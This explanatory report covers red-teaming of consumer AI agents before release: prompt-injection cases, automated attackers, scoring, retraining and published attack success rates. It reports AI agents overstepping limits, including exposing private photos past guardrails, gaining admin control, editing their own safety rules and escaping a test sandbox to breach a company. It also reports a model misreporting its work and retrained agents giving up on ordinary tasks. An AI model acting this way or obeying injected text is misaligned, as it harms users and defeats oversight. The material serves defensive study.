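# Red-teaming consumer AI agent features before public release: practice, limits and what external researchers can verify

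## Consumer agents, prompt injection and the purpose of a red team

A consumer agent is an AI feature, sold to the public, that takes actions for a user in a browser, on a computer or in connected accounts. For example, it can open an airline's site, pick a seat and pay, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about flights. Some consumer agents are extensions to the user's existing browser, some are whole browsers, and the newest run on a virtual computer in the cloud and keep working after the user closes the app. All of them let a language model take actions that can be hard to undo.

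Before releasing a consumer agent feature, vendors commonly have a red team test it. A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures. Much of what outsiders know about the safety of consumer agents comes from vendors' own accounts of this testing.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, describe a browser agent as a model that receives a high-level goal and a starting state, and then produces one action at each step from a defined set of possible actions. Spelled out for a grocery order, it goes like this:

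1. The user gives the task.
2. The surrounding software shows the model the current page, as code, as a screenshot or as both.
3. The model chooses an action, such as a click, some typing or a question to the user.
4. The software carries the action out.
5. The model reads the changed page and chooses again, until it judges the task complete or stops for approval.

Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, viewed web pages only through screenshots and acted on them with a cursor and keyboard. Later products add more to this loop of viewing and acting. According to ETV Bharat's *Meta Launches Muse, A Personal AI Agent That Can Handle Tasks* (2026), Meta's Muse agent first makes a plan, then carries it out in the background. It contacts the user if there is news, or if a step such as a purchase or an outgoing email needs the user's consent.

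Each trip round the loop brings in fresh text, and the user wrote almost none of it.

### How an attacker gets in

The model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the record of earlier actions and the content of the page as a single input. Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate channels, but a language model has to infer from the content which sentences are instructions and who gave them, because the text itself doesn't prove who wrote it.

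Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, aiming to make the agent act for the attacker. Attacks on consumer agents are usually indirect, meaning the instructions arrive through a page, an email or a file and the attacker never has to interact with the agent. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares prompt injection to phishing, with an AI as the target instead of a person. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, but acknowledges in the same piece that this remains a hard, open problem.

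Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails, and one of them appears to come from the user's employer. It contains a request to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and a note that no further confirmation is needed. The agent opens the message because it has to read the emails to summarise them. The attacker's text is then in the model's input alongside the user's request, phrased as an instruction from someone with the authority to give it.

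Anthropic ran an attack with this email against its own browser extension while the extension was processing an inbox, and describes the result in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*: the agent selected the user's emails and deleted them without asking. After Anthropic added new safeguards, the agent identified the message as a likely phishing attempt and left the inbox alone. (Safeguards are the protections around the model: classifiers that flag suspicious content, blocks on certain sites, limits on permissions, requests for confirmation.)

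The attacker in this story needed only an email address and did not steal a password or exploit a software bug. How much damage the attack did depended on what the user had allowed the agent to do, since a read-only agent could not have deleted anything.

It also depends on how the user words the task. OpenAI gives an example in which the user asks an agent to respond to the overnight emails, and one hostile message leads it to look for bank statements and send them to the attacker. OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions, because a broad one, such as to deal with the mail however seems best, makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. In the loop, an attacker's request to delete things would probably seem out of place if the user asked only for a summary, but could look like part of the task if the user asked the agent to handle whatever comes up. OpenAI adds that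 specific instructions do not guarantee protection.

The textbook prompt injection is a line of hidden text ordering the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The mailbox email is subtler, and attacks seem to be becoming more like it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world versions increasingly resemble social engineering, the con tricks people use on each other. Such emails are hard to filter because real IT departments also send emails about tidying mailboxes. "Real-world" probably doesn't mean widespread, though, since four months earlier OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers.

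### Misuse, hijacking and overreach

Agents can cause harm in other ways than by following instructions injected into an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the risks by whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned". In plainer terms, these are misuse by the user, overreach by the model and hijacking by the website.

Misuse means that the user wants the harm. Kumar and colleagues wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, such as sending an email that talks someone into revealing a social security number. They found that models which refused such requests in a chat window often attempted them once they had a browser. For GPT-4o, the share of tasks attempted rose from 12% to 74%. Vendors have since replaced these 2024 models, so the figures are out of date, but the reason for testing the agent separately from the chatbot still holds. The term "jailbreak" also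 belongs under misuse. It means a way of wording a request that gets a model past its trained refusals.

In a hijacking the user is innocent and a third party supplies the harmful instruction, as in the mailbox case.

An agent can overreach without any hostile party, by going beyond what the user authorised while trying to do a task. When Meta launched Muse in September 2026, Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) carried Reuters reporting on internal posts by employees who had tested it. One post described an agent that was asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, but got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. One of its safety executives explained that the model fell slightly short of the company's standard for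 keeping to what the user had asked for and allowed, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

A test made up entirely of attacks will miss both overreach and ordinary mistakes. An agent that orders the wrong dish has made a mistake, but it had permission to order, while the agent in the photo case had no permission for what it opened. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, with no attacker, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

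The categories overlap. A hijacked agent has also exceeded its authority, and OpenAI's card lists prompt injection once as a separate class of risk and once as the "final category for model mistakes". The source of the instruction is a more useful distinction. In one of the card's examples of good behaviour, a user asks Operator to delete every email under a certain label, and the agent selects them and asks whether to proceed. The clicks are nearly the same as in Anthropic's mailbox attack, so a tester who records only the action cannot tell whether the agent is following the user or an attacker.

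No single safeguard covers everything. Training a model to refuse criminal requests does little against an email that tells the agent to delete messages as routine cleanup, because deleting mail is not a crime. Asking the user to confirm an action can catch a hijacked agent, an agent that exceeds its instructions or a simple mistake, provided the user reads the request, but it does not stop a user who wants to cause harm.

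### What a red team is for

A red team's job is to find such failures while the vendor can still fix them. The basic unit of this work is the scenario, which combines a user task, a place where hostile content sits and a harmful goal. In one scenario, for example, the user asks for an inbox summary, an incoming email contains the hostile content, and the attacker's goal is to have mail deleted. A test case is a specific version of a scenario, with a particular mailbox and wording, that a tester can run and score. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A published rate means little unless the publisher says which of these two denominators it uses.

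Good red teams also try to imitate an adaptive attacker, who sees how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. This is the main difference from a benchmark, which gives every system the same fixed set of tests so that scores can be compared. Because the tests are fixed, a benchmark will not show that a refused attack would have worked with a different opening sentence. Kumar and colleagues call their 100 tasks a red-teaming toolkit, but the tasks are a benchmark in this sense. People use the terms loosely, so it is more reliable to look at what the testers did than at the label.

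Penetration testing is the older practice of trying, with permission, to break into software, accounts and networks. In October 2026 OpenAI began to let some subscribers text its "dots" agents through an outside messaging provider, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mention "extensive penetration testing" by its own models and third-party security firms. Such testing can reveal whether a stranger could intercept the messages or pose as the user. Whether the agent would act on a hostile sentence in a genuine email is a separate question, because even a flawless messaging link would not prevent that.

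An auditor compares a system and its records with criteria set in advance and reports whether they match. An audit doesn't have to involve an attack. It could confirm that a vendor did the red-teaming it promised, which a red team cannot credibly confirm about its own work.

A red team's results depend heavily on its access. Staff inside the company can switch safeguards off to see what the bare model does. An outsider who starts after release can usually do only black-box testing, with the same access as an ordinary user. Even that can be against the rules, since under the Operator card users may not bypass any protective measure. Researchers therefore ask for a safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith within stated rules.

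Everyone else depends on the system card, a vendor's published report on the testing and risks of a model or product. The card does not always match the product on sale. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI's launch post for its Atlas browser mostly referred readers concerned about prompt injection to a card written three months earlier for a different product. For the dots agents, OpenAI (2026) added a separate appendix to the underlying model's card on launch day.

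### Previews and products

A preview is a release to limited or warned users before general availability, labelled "research preview", "beta" or "experimental". It is partly marketing and partly further testing. OpenAI released Operator to a limited group to watch real use closely and strengthen the safeguards before a broader release. Anthropic gave its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers, saying that internal testing cannot reproduce how people browse. It looked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups, and recommended that they keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites.

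So the users of a preview are, in effect, among its testers, and they test it on their own mailboxes. The label is a poor guide to how many of them there are. Anthropic's "beta" of November 2025 went to every subscriber on its Max plan. A label can also cover only part of a product. Enterprise customers first got dots as a beta that was switched off by default, while individual subscribers on the more expensive plans got it without the beta label.

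The main products follow, each with the latest release stage and its date.

- ChatGPT agent (July 2025). OpenAI launched it on 17 July as a ChatGPT feature that carries out tasks on its own computer. The company has since marked OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) as outdated and directs readers to newer products.
- Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome (August 2025). Anthropic began the 1,000-user pilot on 25 August, opened a beta to all Max subscribers on 24 November and extended access to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December.
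- Perplexity Comet (2025). eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* already counted this browser agent among the direct competitors when Anthropic's pilot began.
- ChatGPT Atlas (October 2025). OpenAI announced the retirement of this browser on 9 July 2026, with 9 August as its last day, and moved the agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A new agent for longer tasks, ChatGPT Work, came out on the day of the announcement.
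- Gemini Spark (May 2026). CBS News named Google's assistant as a competitor to Muse and dots on 29 September 2026.
- Muse (September 2026). Meta released the agent on 8 September, in the United States only, through its own app and WhatsApp, after a delay from April that Meta attributed to security work. It was still on the market on 19 October, when a security expert told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would not trust it, or dots, with his email or bank details.
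- Dots (September 2026). OpenAI introduced these always-on agents on 29 September for its Pro and Business Premium plans, with Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK left out. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced them for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. OpenAI had no date to offer for free accounts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

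Meta's Muse and Muse Spark are easy to confuse. Muse is the agent that people install, and Muse Spark is the language model that powers it (Android Authority, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). Meta released the model months before the agent. The agent adds access to the user's accounts, a virtual computer and a second agent, Sentinel, that checks what Muse tries to do online. A safety result for Muse Spark in a chat window therefore does not show how Muse behaves with access to someone's inbox.

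## How a vendor tests an agent feature before launch

Red-teaming an agent that can read a subscriber's mail, browse the web while logged in to the subscriber's accounts, and send, buy or delete things takes roughly nine steps. Vendors tend to describe only parts of their campaigns, but hired testers and academic researchers have written up enough of theirs to fill many of the gaps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
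|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the agent can read and do | The product, its permissions and its servers | An inventory and an agreed scope |
| 2. Choose attackers and harmful goals | The inventory | Who attacks, with what access, to achieve what |
| 3. Write scenarios and test cases | Attackers, goals and ordinary user tasks | Cases that a tester can run and score |
| 4. Build the environment | The cases | Fake accounts, mailboxes and sites |
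| 5. Attack | The environment, human testers, attack programs | Records of what the agent did |
| 6. Decide what counts as success | The records and a scoring rule | A set of working attacks, and a rate |
| 7. Fix | The working attacks | A retrained model or changed safeguards |
| 8. Retest | The changed product, old attacks and new ones | A before-and-after comparison |
| 9. Decide on release | The comparison and the failures that remain | A launch, a preview, a narrower feature or a delay |

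In practice the steps overlap. When an attack works in an unexpected way, the team may go back to the inventory to add something it left out.

### What the agent can reach

The inventory cannot list everything an agent might read, so a red team can only test a sample. For the Atlas browser, the possible sources included emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls this range "effectively unbounded".

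Product teams still get the list of actions an agent can take wrong, even though it is finite. In July 2026 Mondaq, a website that carries articles by law firms, published one firm's account of attacking an unnamed consumer assistant. The firm first settles which test accounts to use, what data its testers may open, what actions they may not take, when to stop and how to report urgent problems. Then it observes what the agent will do. Often the agent will do more than the product team intended, because someone added a convenience, such as letting it install a helper program, that in effect lets it run anything.

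In this case, the testers used only the chat box that every customer has and gained full administrative control of the cloud machine the agent ran on, largely by asking the agent for it. When the agent lacked administrator rights or a route to the outside network, it looked for a workaround and described each step as help with the user's problem. Its safety rules were ordinary text files that its own account could edit, so the testers removed them. The agent then planned an attack on its surroundings, which the testers did not carry out, and wrote an email with hidden instructions meant to take over another user's agent.

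The firm sells assessments of this kind, and without the product's name nobody outside can check the story. But a red team at the chipmaker NVIDIA found similar weaknesses in several agents over six months. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four that kept coming back:

- People could use an agent that held somebody else's credentials, simply because they were on the same internal network.
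- The agent's tools allowed it to run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited the agent's outgoing network connections.
- Passwords and access tokens lay in plain text where the agent could read them.

Most of these were chat-connected agents of the sort companies give to staff, so the frequencies may not carry over to consumer products, although NVIDIA thinks the patterns do. Where a company had restricted outgoing connections, the red team had to do everything through the agent, which made the work slower and less reliable. Even then, the testers could often get the agent to print credentials in the chat.

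A prompt-injection score for the model alone would not reveal any of these weaknesses. Even if a model ignores 99 out of 100 hostile emails, the one it obeys is dangerous if the system around it stores every password in plain text and can connect to anywhere. A campaign that tests only how the model responds to text misses much of what determines the damage, so servers, credentials and permissions belong in the inventory along with the mailbox.

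### Attackers, goals and scenarios

The law firm played a hostile customer. To test hijacking, the team needs someone with far less access, who can only write text where the agent will read it. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attacker for agents that operate a whole computer. The attacker controls one bounded area, such as a forum post. It cannot change the user's request or the operating system, and it does nothing more once the agent has started.

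The vendor also has to decide how much the attacker knows. Red teams often say that they tested against an "adaptive" attacker, but the word has two meanings, and an attacker can fit one without fitting the other. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning papers have used it for someone who knows how the defence works, while security specialists use it for someone who keeps attacking and adjusts after each result.

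Testers usually choose harmful goals that cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional division in computer security. For the mail agent, these could be leaking tax documents, altering the bank details on an invoice and wiping the inbox. Testers can be tempted to pick goals that are easy to score. OpenAI complains that most earlier automated red-teaming stopped at getting an agent to output a particular string or make one unintended tool call, whereas a fraudulent bank transfer takes many steps.

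A vendor builds test scenarios by combining attackers, goals and ordinary user tasks, and each scenario can yield many test cases. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool with 820 attack texts taken from six published benchmarks. A tester can wrap each text in three ways and insert it at six points on a page. That makes 14,760 combinations for a single web page, all of which could involve the same user task. A vendor can therefore run thousands of test cases while covering only a few scenarios.

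The test set also needs ordinary tasks with no attacker. Testers use them to check whether the agent does more than the user asked, and whether it is still useful after a fix.

### A place to run the attacks

The team builds a mock environment with invented people, mailboxes, shops and forums so that a test doesn't empty a real inbox or pay a real invoice. Xiong and colleagues ran each agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and planted the attacks in the database of a forum that the agent would visit.

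A test set of this kind never fully reproduces the web. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a company allows its agent to visit only approved sites. Benchmarks put their hostile text on mock pages outside that list, so the agent can reach them only if someone relaxes the rule, and the test then covers a different system from the one the company will run. Several popular tools send hostile text straight to the model, so they never test the path from a page to an agent with access to accounts.

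IPI-proxy sits on the network between the agent and the real sites. When the agent requests an approved page, the tool inserts hostile text into the site's response without changing the site itself. If the agent obeys an instruction to send data out, a separate server records the incoming request, giving the tester proof without modifying the agent.

The paper describes a tool and its design, so it offers no evidence about how any product performs. The method relies on a server that waits for outgoing data, which will not detect an agent that deletes the user's files. Some of the insertions are also invisible on the rendered page, so an agent that views pages only through screenshots, as Operator did, would probably never encounter them.

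Test environments can also fail to contain a model. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI has since restructured its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now thinks it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape the containment. This is in tension with what Chen and colleagues want, since live pages make the test more realistic but also give a misbehaving agent a way to reach outside systems.

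### OpenAI's trained attacker

Once the environment is ready, the vendor can begin the attack. OpenAI gave the most detailed public account of a vendor's automated attacker on 22 December 2025, when it described the one for Atlas. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward for working.

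Unusually, the attacker tests its injections while it is still reasoning. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the victim agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, then repeats the process several times before settling on a final attack.

The attacker would learn very little from being told only that an attempt failed. A record of the agent's reasoning might show that it read the hostile email, treated it as legitimate for two steps and then stopped at an unfamiliar address, which the attacker can account for in the next draft. Outsiders cannot refine their attacks as well because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, which the company considers a deliberate advantage over real attackers.

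OpenAI gives three reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. It suits harmful goals that take many steps and give a reward only at the end. The attacker is a frontier model, so it should improve as the underlying models do. Trying, failing and adjusting at scale also resembles what a determined human attacker does.

OpenAI says the attacker could steer an agent through harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI did not disclose how many strategies were new, how often the attacks worked or how closely the simulator matches the real product.

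In one published example, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

The example is good because the user's request is so ordinary. The user did not open the hostile email or ask the agent to act on it. A tester who thought only about obviously risky tasks, such as payments, might never have paired an out-of-office reply with anything harmful.

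### Human testers and automated ones

A month before OpenAI's post, Anthropic wrote that human security researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors." OpenAI's claim that its program found strategies its human testers had missed seems to contradict this.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements about human and automated attackers may not contradict each other. OpenAI claimed only that its program found things human testers had not, not that it beat them overall, and it didn't say how much they found that the program missed. The two companies may also have been describing different kinds of program. The automated attacker in Anthropic's post tries and combines techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment, and would probably not be more inventive than a good human tester. OpenAI's attacker writes new text and learns from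 the outcome. Neither company published the comparison behind its statement. Both statements date from late 2025, and attack programs built on newer models have probably narrowed any gap.

People still notice things nobody told them to look for, which is hard to automate. The law firm's testers found that the agent could edit its own safety rules. A program rewarded for making an inbox disappear gets no reward for finding that. Programs are better at persistence because they can attack the same case hundreds of times and repeat the attacks after every fix, which no vendor could ask of its staff.

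An automated attacker can be useful without access to the target model's hidden reasoning. The one that Xiong and colleagues built sees only the screens, the actions, whether the attack worked and any explanation the model returns. After a failure, a second language model diagnoses what went wrong and writes a short principle for avoiding it, which goes into a library for later attacks. With up to ten attempts at each of 50 cases, this method succeeded on 24% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The benchmark's fixed, handwritten attack succeeded on 4% and 0% respectively. Some of the gap may come from having more attempts. Principles learned against the older Claude Opus 4.6 also improved attacks on the other two models, so an attacker could practise on one company's agent and then target another's.

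### What counts as a success

The team should write down the scoring rule before anyone attacks, since it is easy afterwards to find reasons why an embarrassing case doesn't count. A program can score an attack by checking the state of the simulated environment, such as whether a file was deleted or a permission changed. A tracking server can record any stolen data it receives. A second language model can also read the record of the attack and judge the result. This method is flexible, but Xiong and colleagues note that an attacker can manipulate the judging model too, so they rely on state checks.

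The definition of a successful attack needs as much care as the instrument used to measure it. Xiong and colleagues count an attack only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and also finishes the user's task in the same run, which is reasonable because a user who gets the expected result has less reason to suspect anything. But under this definition the resignation letter would be recorded as unsuccessful, even though it cost someone a job, because the agent never wrote the out-of-office reply. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only one kind of compromise. In contrast, He and colleagues count the hijacking whether or not the agent finishes the user's task, and record the task separately, which seems safer for a vendor.

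Confirmation requests also make it harder to score an attack. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before certain consequential actions, including sending an email, though it does not mention such a request when describing the resignation example. If an agent writes the letter and then stops to ask, one team could count the attack as successful because the model was fooled, while another could count it as stopped by the safeguards. Both readings are reasonable, but they measure different things and can produce very different attack success rates from the same records.

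### Fixing, and the trouble with a large haul

A vendor can respond to a working attack by repairing the model or the safeguards around it. OpenAI did both after its automated attacker found a new class of injections in Atlas. It used adversarial training, running the browser agent against the attacker to teach it to ignore planted instructions and stay with the user's task, and gave priority to attacks that still worked. It then shipped the retrained model to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it places in the model's input. Atlas had been on the market for two months by then, so the campaign had evidently continued after launch.

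NVIDIA has less confidence in fixes that depend on a model's judgement. Its red team regularly bypassed instructions in the prompt and second models meant to catch bad behaviour. NVIDIA recommends starting with controls that the agent cannot alter, such as blocking outgoing connections by default and using short-lived credentials limited to one narrow purpose. Retraining may still be needed, because a mail agent must be able to send mail, and permission settings cannot distinguish a resignation email the user wants to send from one prompted by planted instructions.

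Retraining depends on the quality of the attacks used. In the PIPETTE study, He and colleagues tested whether more attacks are better. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, on 560 pairs of user tasks and harmful goals, and kept every injection that worked. PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

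The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning, and attacked both copies in three ways that neither had met in training. They took the worst of the three results for each copy. The copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and the copy trained on the smaller one on 11 (27.5%) (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). Zorz and colleagues chose these hard tasks because simpler attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the percentages don't show how often an ordinary task would be hijacked.

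They attribute this to the attack programs repeating themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can collect reward by reusing that trick on task after task. Both programs include a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their program satisfied its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), another paper on automated red-teaming, criticizes measures of textual distance for the same reason and argues for counting the distinct techniques an attacker can make work.

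To compare the attacks by strategy rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to at most a few dozen strategies, then scored from 0 to 1 how fully those strategies could explain a set of attacks that neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith had produced. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's stagnated or declined after the early rounds, even as the number of attacks kept growing.

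Their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red, receives an extra reward on top of the usual one:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

Here S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is the degree to which known strategies explain it. A working attack gets nearly the full bonus if its strategy is new, and almost none if it repeats an old one, because E is then near 1. A failed attack gets no bonus, even if it is novel. The program rebuilds its list of known strategies every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon stops earning the bonus.

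PIPETTE-Red collected 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and training on them in the same way reduced the worst result to 20%. So a large collection does no harm in itself, and it helps if the attacks differ from one another.

The ordering of PISmith and RL-Hammer held in three of four set-ups, which covered two training methods and two models far smaller than those in commercial agents. The large gap appeared in only one set-up. In the other three, the difference was one or two tasks out of 40, and in one of those it favoured the larger collection. He and colleagues also concede that nobody has checked their strategy grader against human judgement, and that they have not shown low variety to be the only cause. The study gives good reason to doubt a claim that an agent is safe because it trained on thousands of successful attacks, unless the vendor can also state how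 many kinds of attack there were. It does not establish that a larger collection of attacks makes an agent weaker.

Fixes can also make an agent less useful. An agent can learn to give up whenever something in a page looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task undone. In the worst case that He and colleagues measured, the small Llama model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to 15% after training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Their own full method avoided this loss, partly by teaching the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request.

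### Testing again

A retest has to replay the old attacks and then try new ones against the repaired agent, because replaying alone makes the fix look more effective than it is. *AutoPI* cites earlier work on twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Once the attacker adapted, the success rate rose above 90% against most of the twelve.

The PIPETTE experiments contain a milder case. He and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, an earlier training-based defence, on the Llama model. It let through less than 1% of fixed attacks on average, but 12.5% under a search that kept rewriting its attacks, up to 248 times per task. The second figure comes from the 40 hard tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a vendor who tested only fixed attacks would overestimate how well the defence works.

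Teams are tempted to stop there because further testing is expensive. Running both of the study's rewriting attacks on all 420 task pairs could have taken up to 209,160 agent runs for each defence, so the researchers used only 40 pairs. A company can afford more runs than a university group, but it also has more products to test and less time before launch. He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and repair, and they acknowledge that one round cannot reveal weaknesses introduced by the repair.

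Anthropic published a retest of its Chrome extension that used the same attacker against no safeguards, the original preview's safeguards and new ones, so readers can see how much each set of safeguards contributed. With no safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The original safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while the new ones reduced it to 1.4%. The original safeguards helped somewhat more with Sonnet 4, where they cut the rate from 13.8% to 10.7%.

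### Deciding whether to release

Anthropic wrote that these improvements had informed its decision to move the extension from research preview to beta. It also described a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. It did not state what rate would have kept the extension in preview, so the decision evidently depended on judgement as well as the test results.

OpenAI described its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A model passes through three stages: research, in which staff train and test it in sealed environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which outside people and organisations get access. It needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and at each stage OpenAI asks whether the protections, taken together, are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. During research,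 the company relies on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident that the model will behave as intended. As the model gains access to more things, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and the system's permission controls. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" means that OpenAI could make some decisions without the advisory group's review. According to an earlier statement by OpenAI (2025), the advisory group draws on several departments, assesses risks and protections, and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The board committee can delay a major release until safety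 concerns are resolved.

A vendor runs these stages for a model and may release the agent built on it months later, as Meta did with Muse. The team then has to return to the inventory and test the new permissions as if nobody had tested the system before.

A vendor can decide against release after testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI objected to the model's trouble staying in scope and to how it reported its work to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described to CBS News a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", meaning a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had been less lazy than earlier models. He and colleagues found the same tension in their retrained agents, but from the opposite direction.

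## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is a fraction:

attack success rate = attacks that worked ÷ attacks counted

The tester decides what goes into the numerator and the denominator, and those decisions can change the result a lot. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, reports a test of the model with no safeguards around it. Anthropic planted hostile text in 129 web environments and made ten attempts in each. The same runs produced two different rates, because the agent obeyed the attacker in 31.5% of attempts but at least once in 62.8% of environments.

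(Anthropic calls each environment a "scenario", but in the terms used here it is closer to a test case.)

### What goes into the fraction

The rate per attempt is how often an attack works on a single try. The rate per test case is the share of situations an attacker can break given enough tries, so it can only rise as the tester allows more of them. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on a graphical desktop, 6.21% of attempts worked, but 200 attempts per case broke 9 of the 14 cases. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a coding environment the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

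An agent also has to see hostile instructions before it can follow them. In the Opus 4.8 browser test, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model viewed. That seems fair, since a clumsy agent that never opens the page containing the attack would otherwise look robust. But two models that take different routes through a site are then scored on slightly different sets of attacks. For the later Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic chose environments in which the model always sees the attack.

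An attack success rate measured without safeguards describes the model alone, which is useful to engineers but doesn't match what customers use. For example, Claude Cowork, where Anthropic ran its later browser tests, never runs without some protection. A rate measured with safeguards is closer to the product, provided the user has the same settings as the testers. In August 2025 Anthropic ran all its tests of the Chrome extension in "autonomous mode", in which the agent acts with few interruptions. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, noted that Anthropic did not recommend this mode and that the default settings asked for confirmation before high-risk actions. The published rate therefore probably overstates the danger to people who read those requests carefully, and is a better guide for people who approve them without reading.

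Anthropic's models can "think", meaning they write out reasoning before they act, and an attack success rate measured with thinking on is no guide to the rate with it off. With thinking on, attacks on the unprotected Opus 4.8 succeeded more often in the browser test (31.5% of attempts, against 17.8% with it off) and less often in the coding test (7.03% against 17.44%).

The number of attacks that worked, which is the numerator, depends on who judges success and what they count as success, as with the resignation letter. A program that checks only whether the mailbox is empty will count an attack as failed if the agent tried to empty it but hit an error, even though the attacker still controlled the agent.

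Graders also make mistakes, and these matter more as rates fall. If a language model grades 1,290 attempts and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless runs as successful attacks, it will report about 13 successes even if there were none. This error hardly matters when the true rate is 20%, but at 0.1% most of the reported successes would be false. Human graders can recognise a harm that nobody anticipated, but they tire, and few teams can afford to have people read thousands of runs. Anthropic's recent browser tests use a programmatic checker inside each environment, which avoids most false alarms but detects only the harm it was written to look for.

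### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic has published rates for its browser agent several times, and it is tempting to line them up.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 23.6% without mitigations and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases representing 29 attack scenarios. Twenty-nine successes in 123 cases would give 23.6% (the match with the number of scenarios is apparently a coincidence). But no whole number of successes out of 123 gives 11.2%, since 13 would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%.

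Anthropic's post doesn't explain the denominator. Repeated runs would account for the 11.2% figure, since ten runs of each of the 123 cases make 1,230 attempts, and 138 successes would round to 11.2%. A second test with slightly different cases would also account for it, because 14 out of 125 is exactly 11.2%. A reader cannot tell which happened, or whether 23.6% is a share of cases or of attempts.

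The label on the first figure is unclear too. The text describes it as the rate "without our safety mitigations", but the caption to a chart that seems to show the same comparison describes the browser agent with "only previous safety mitigations", which implies that some were in place.

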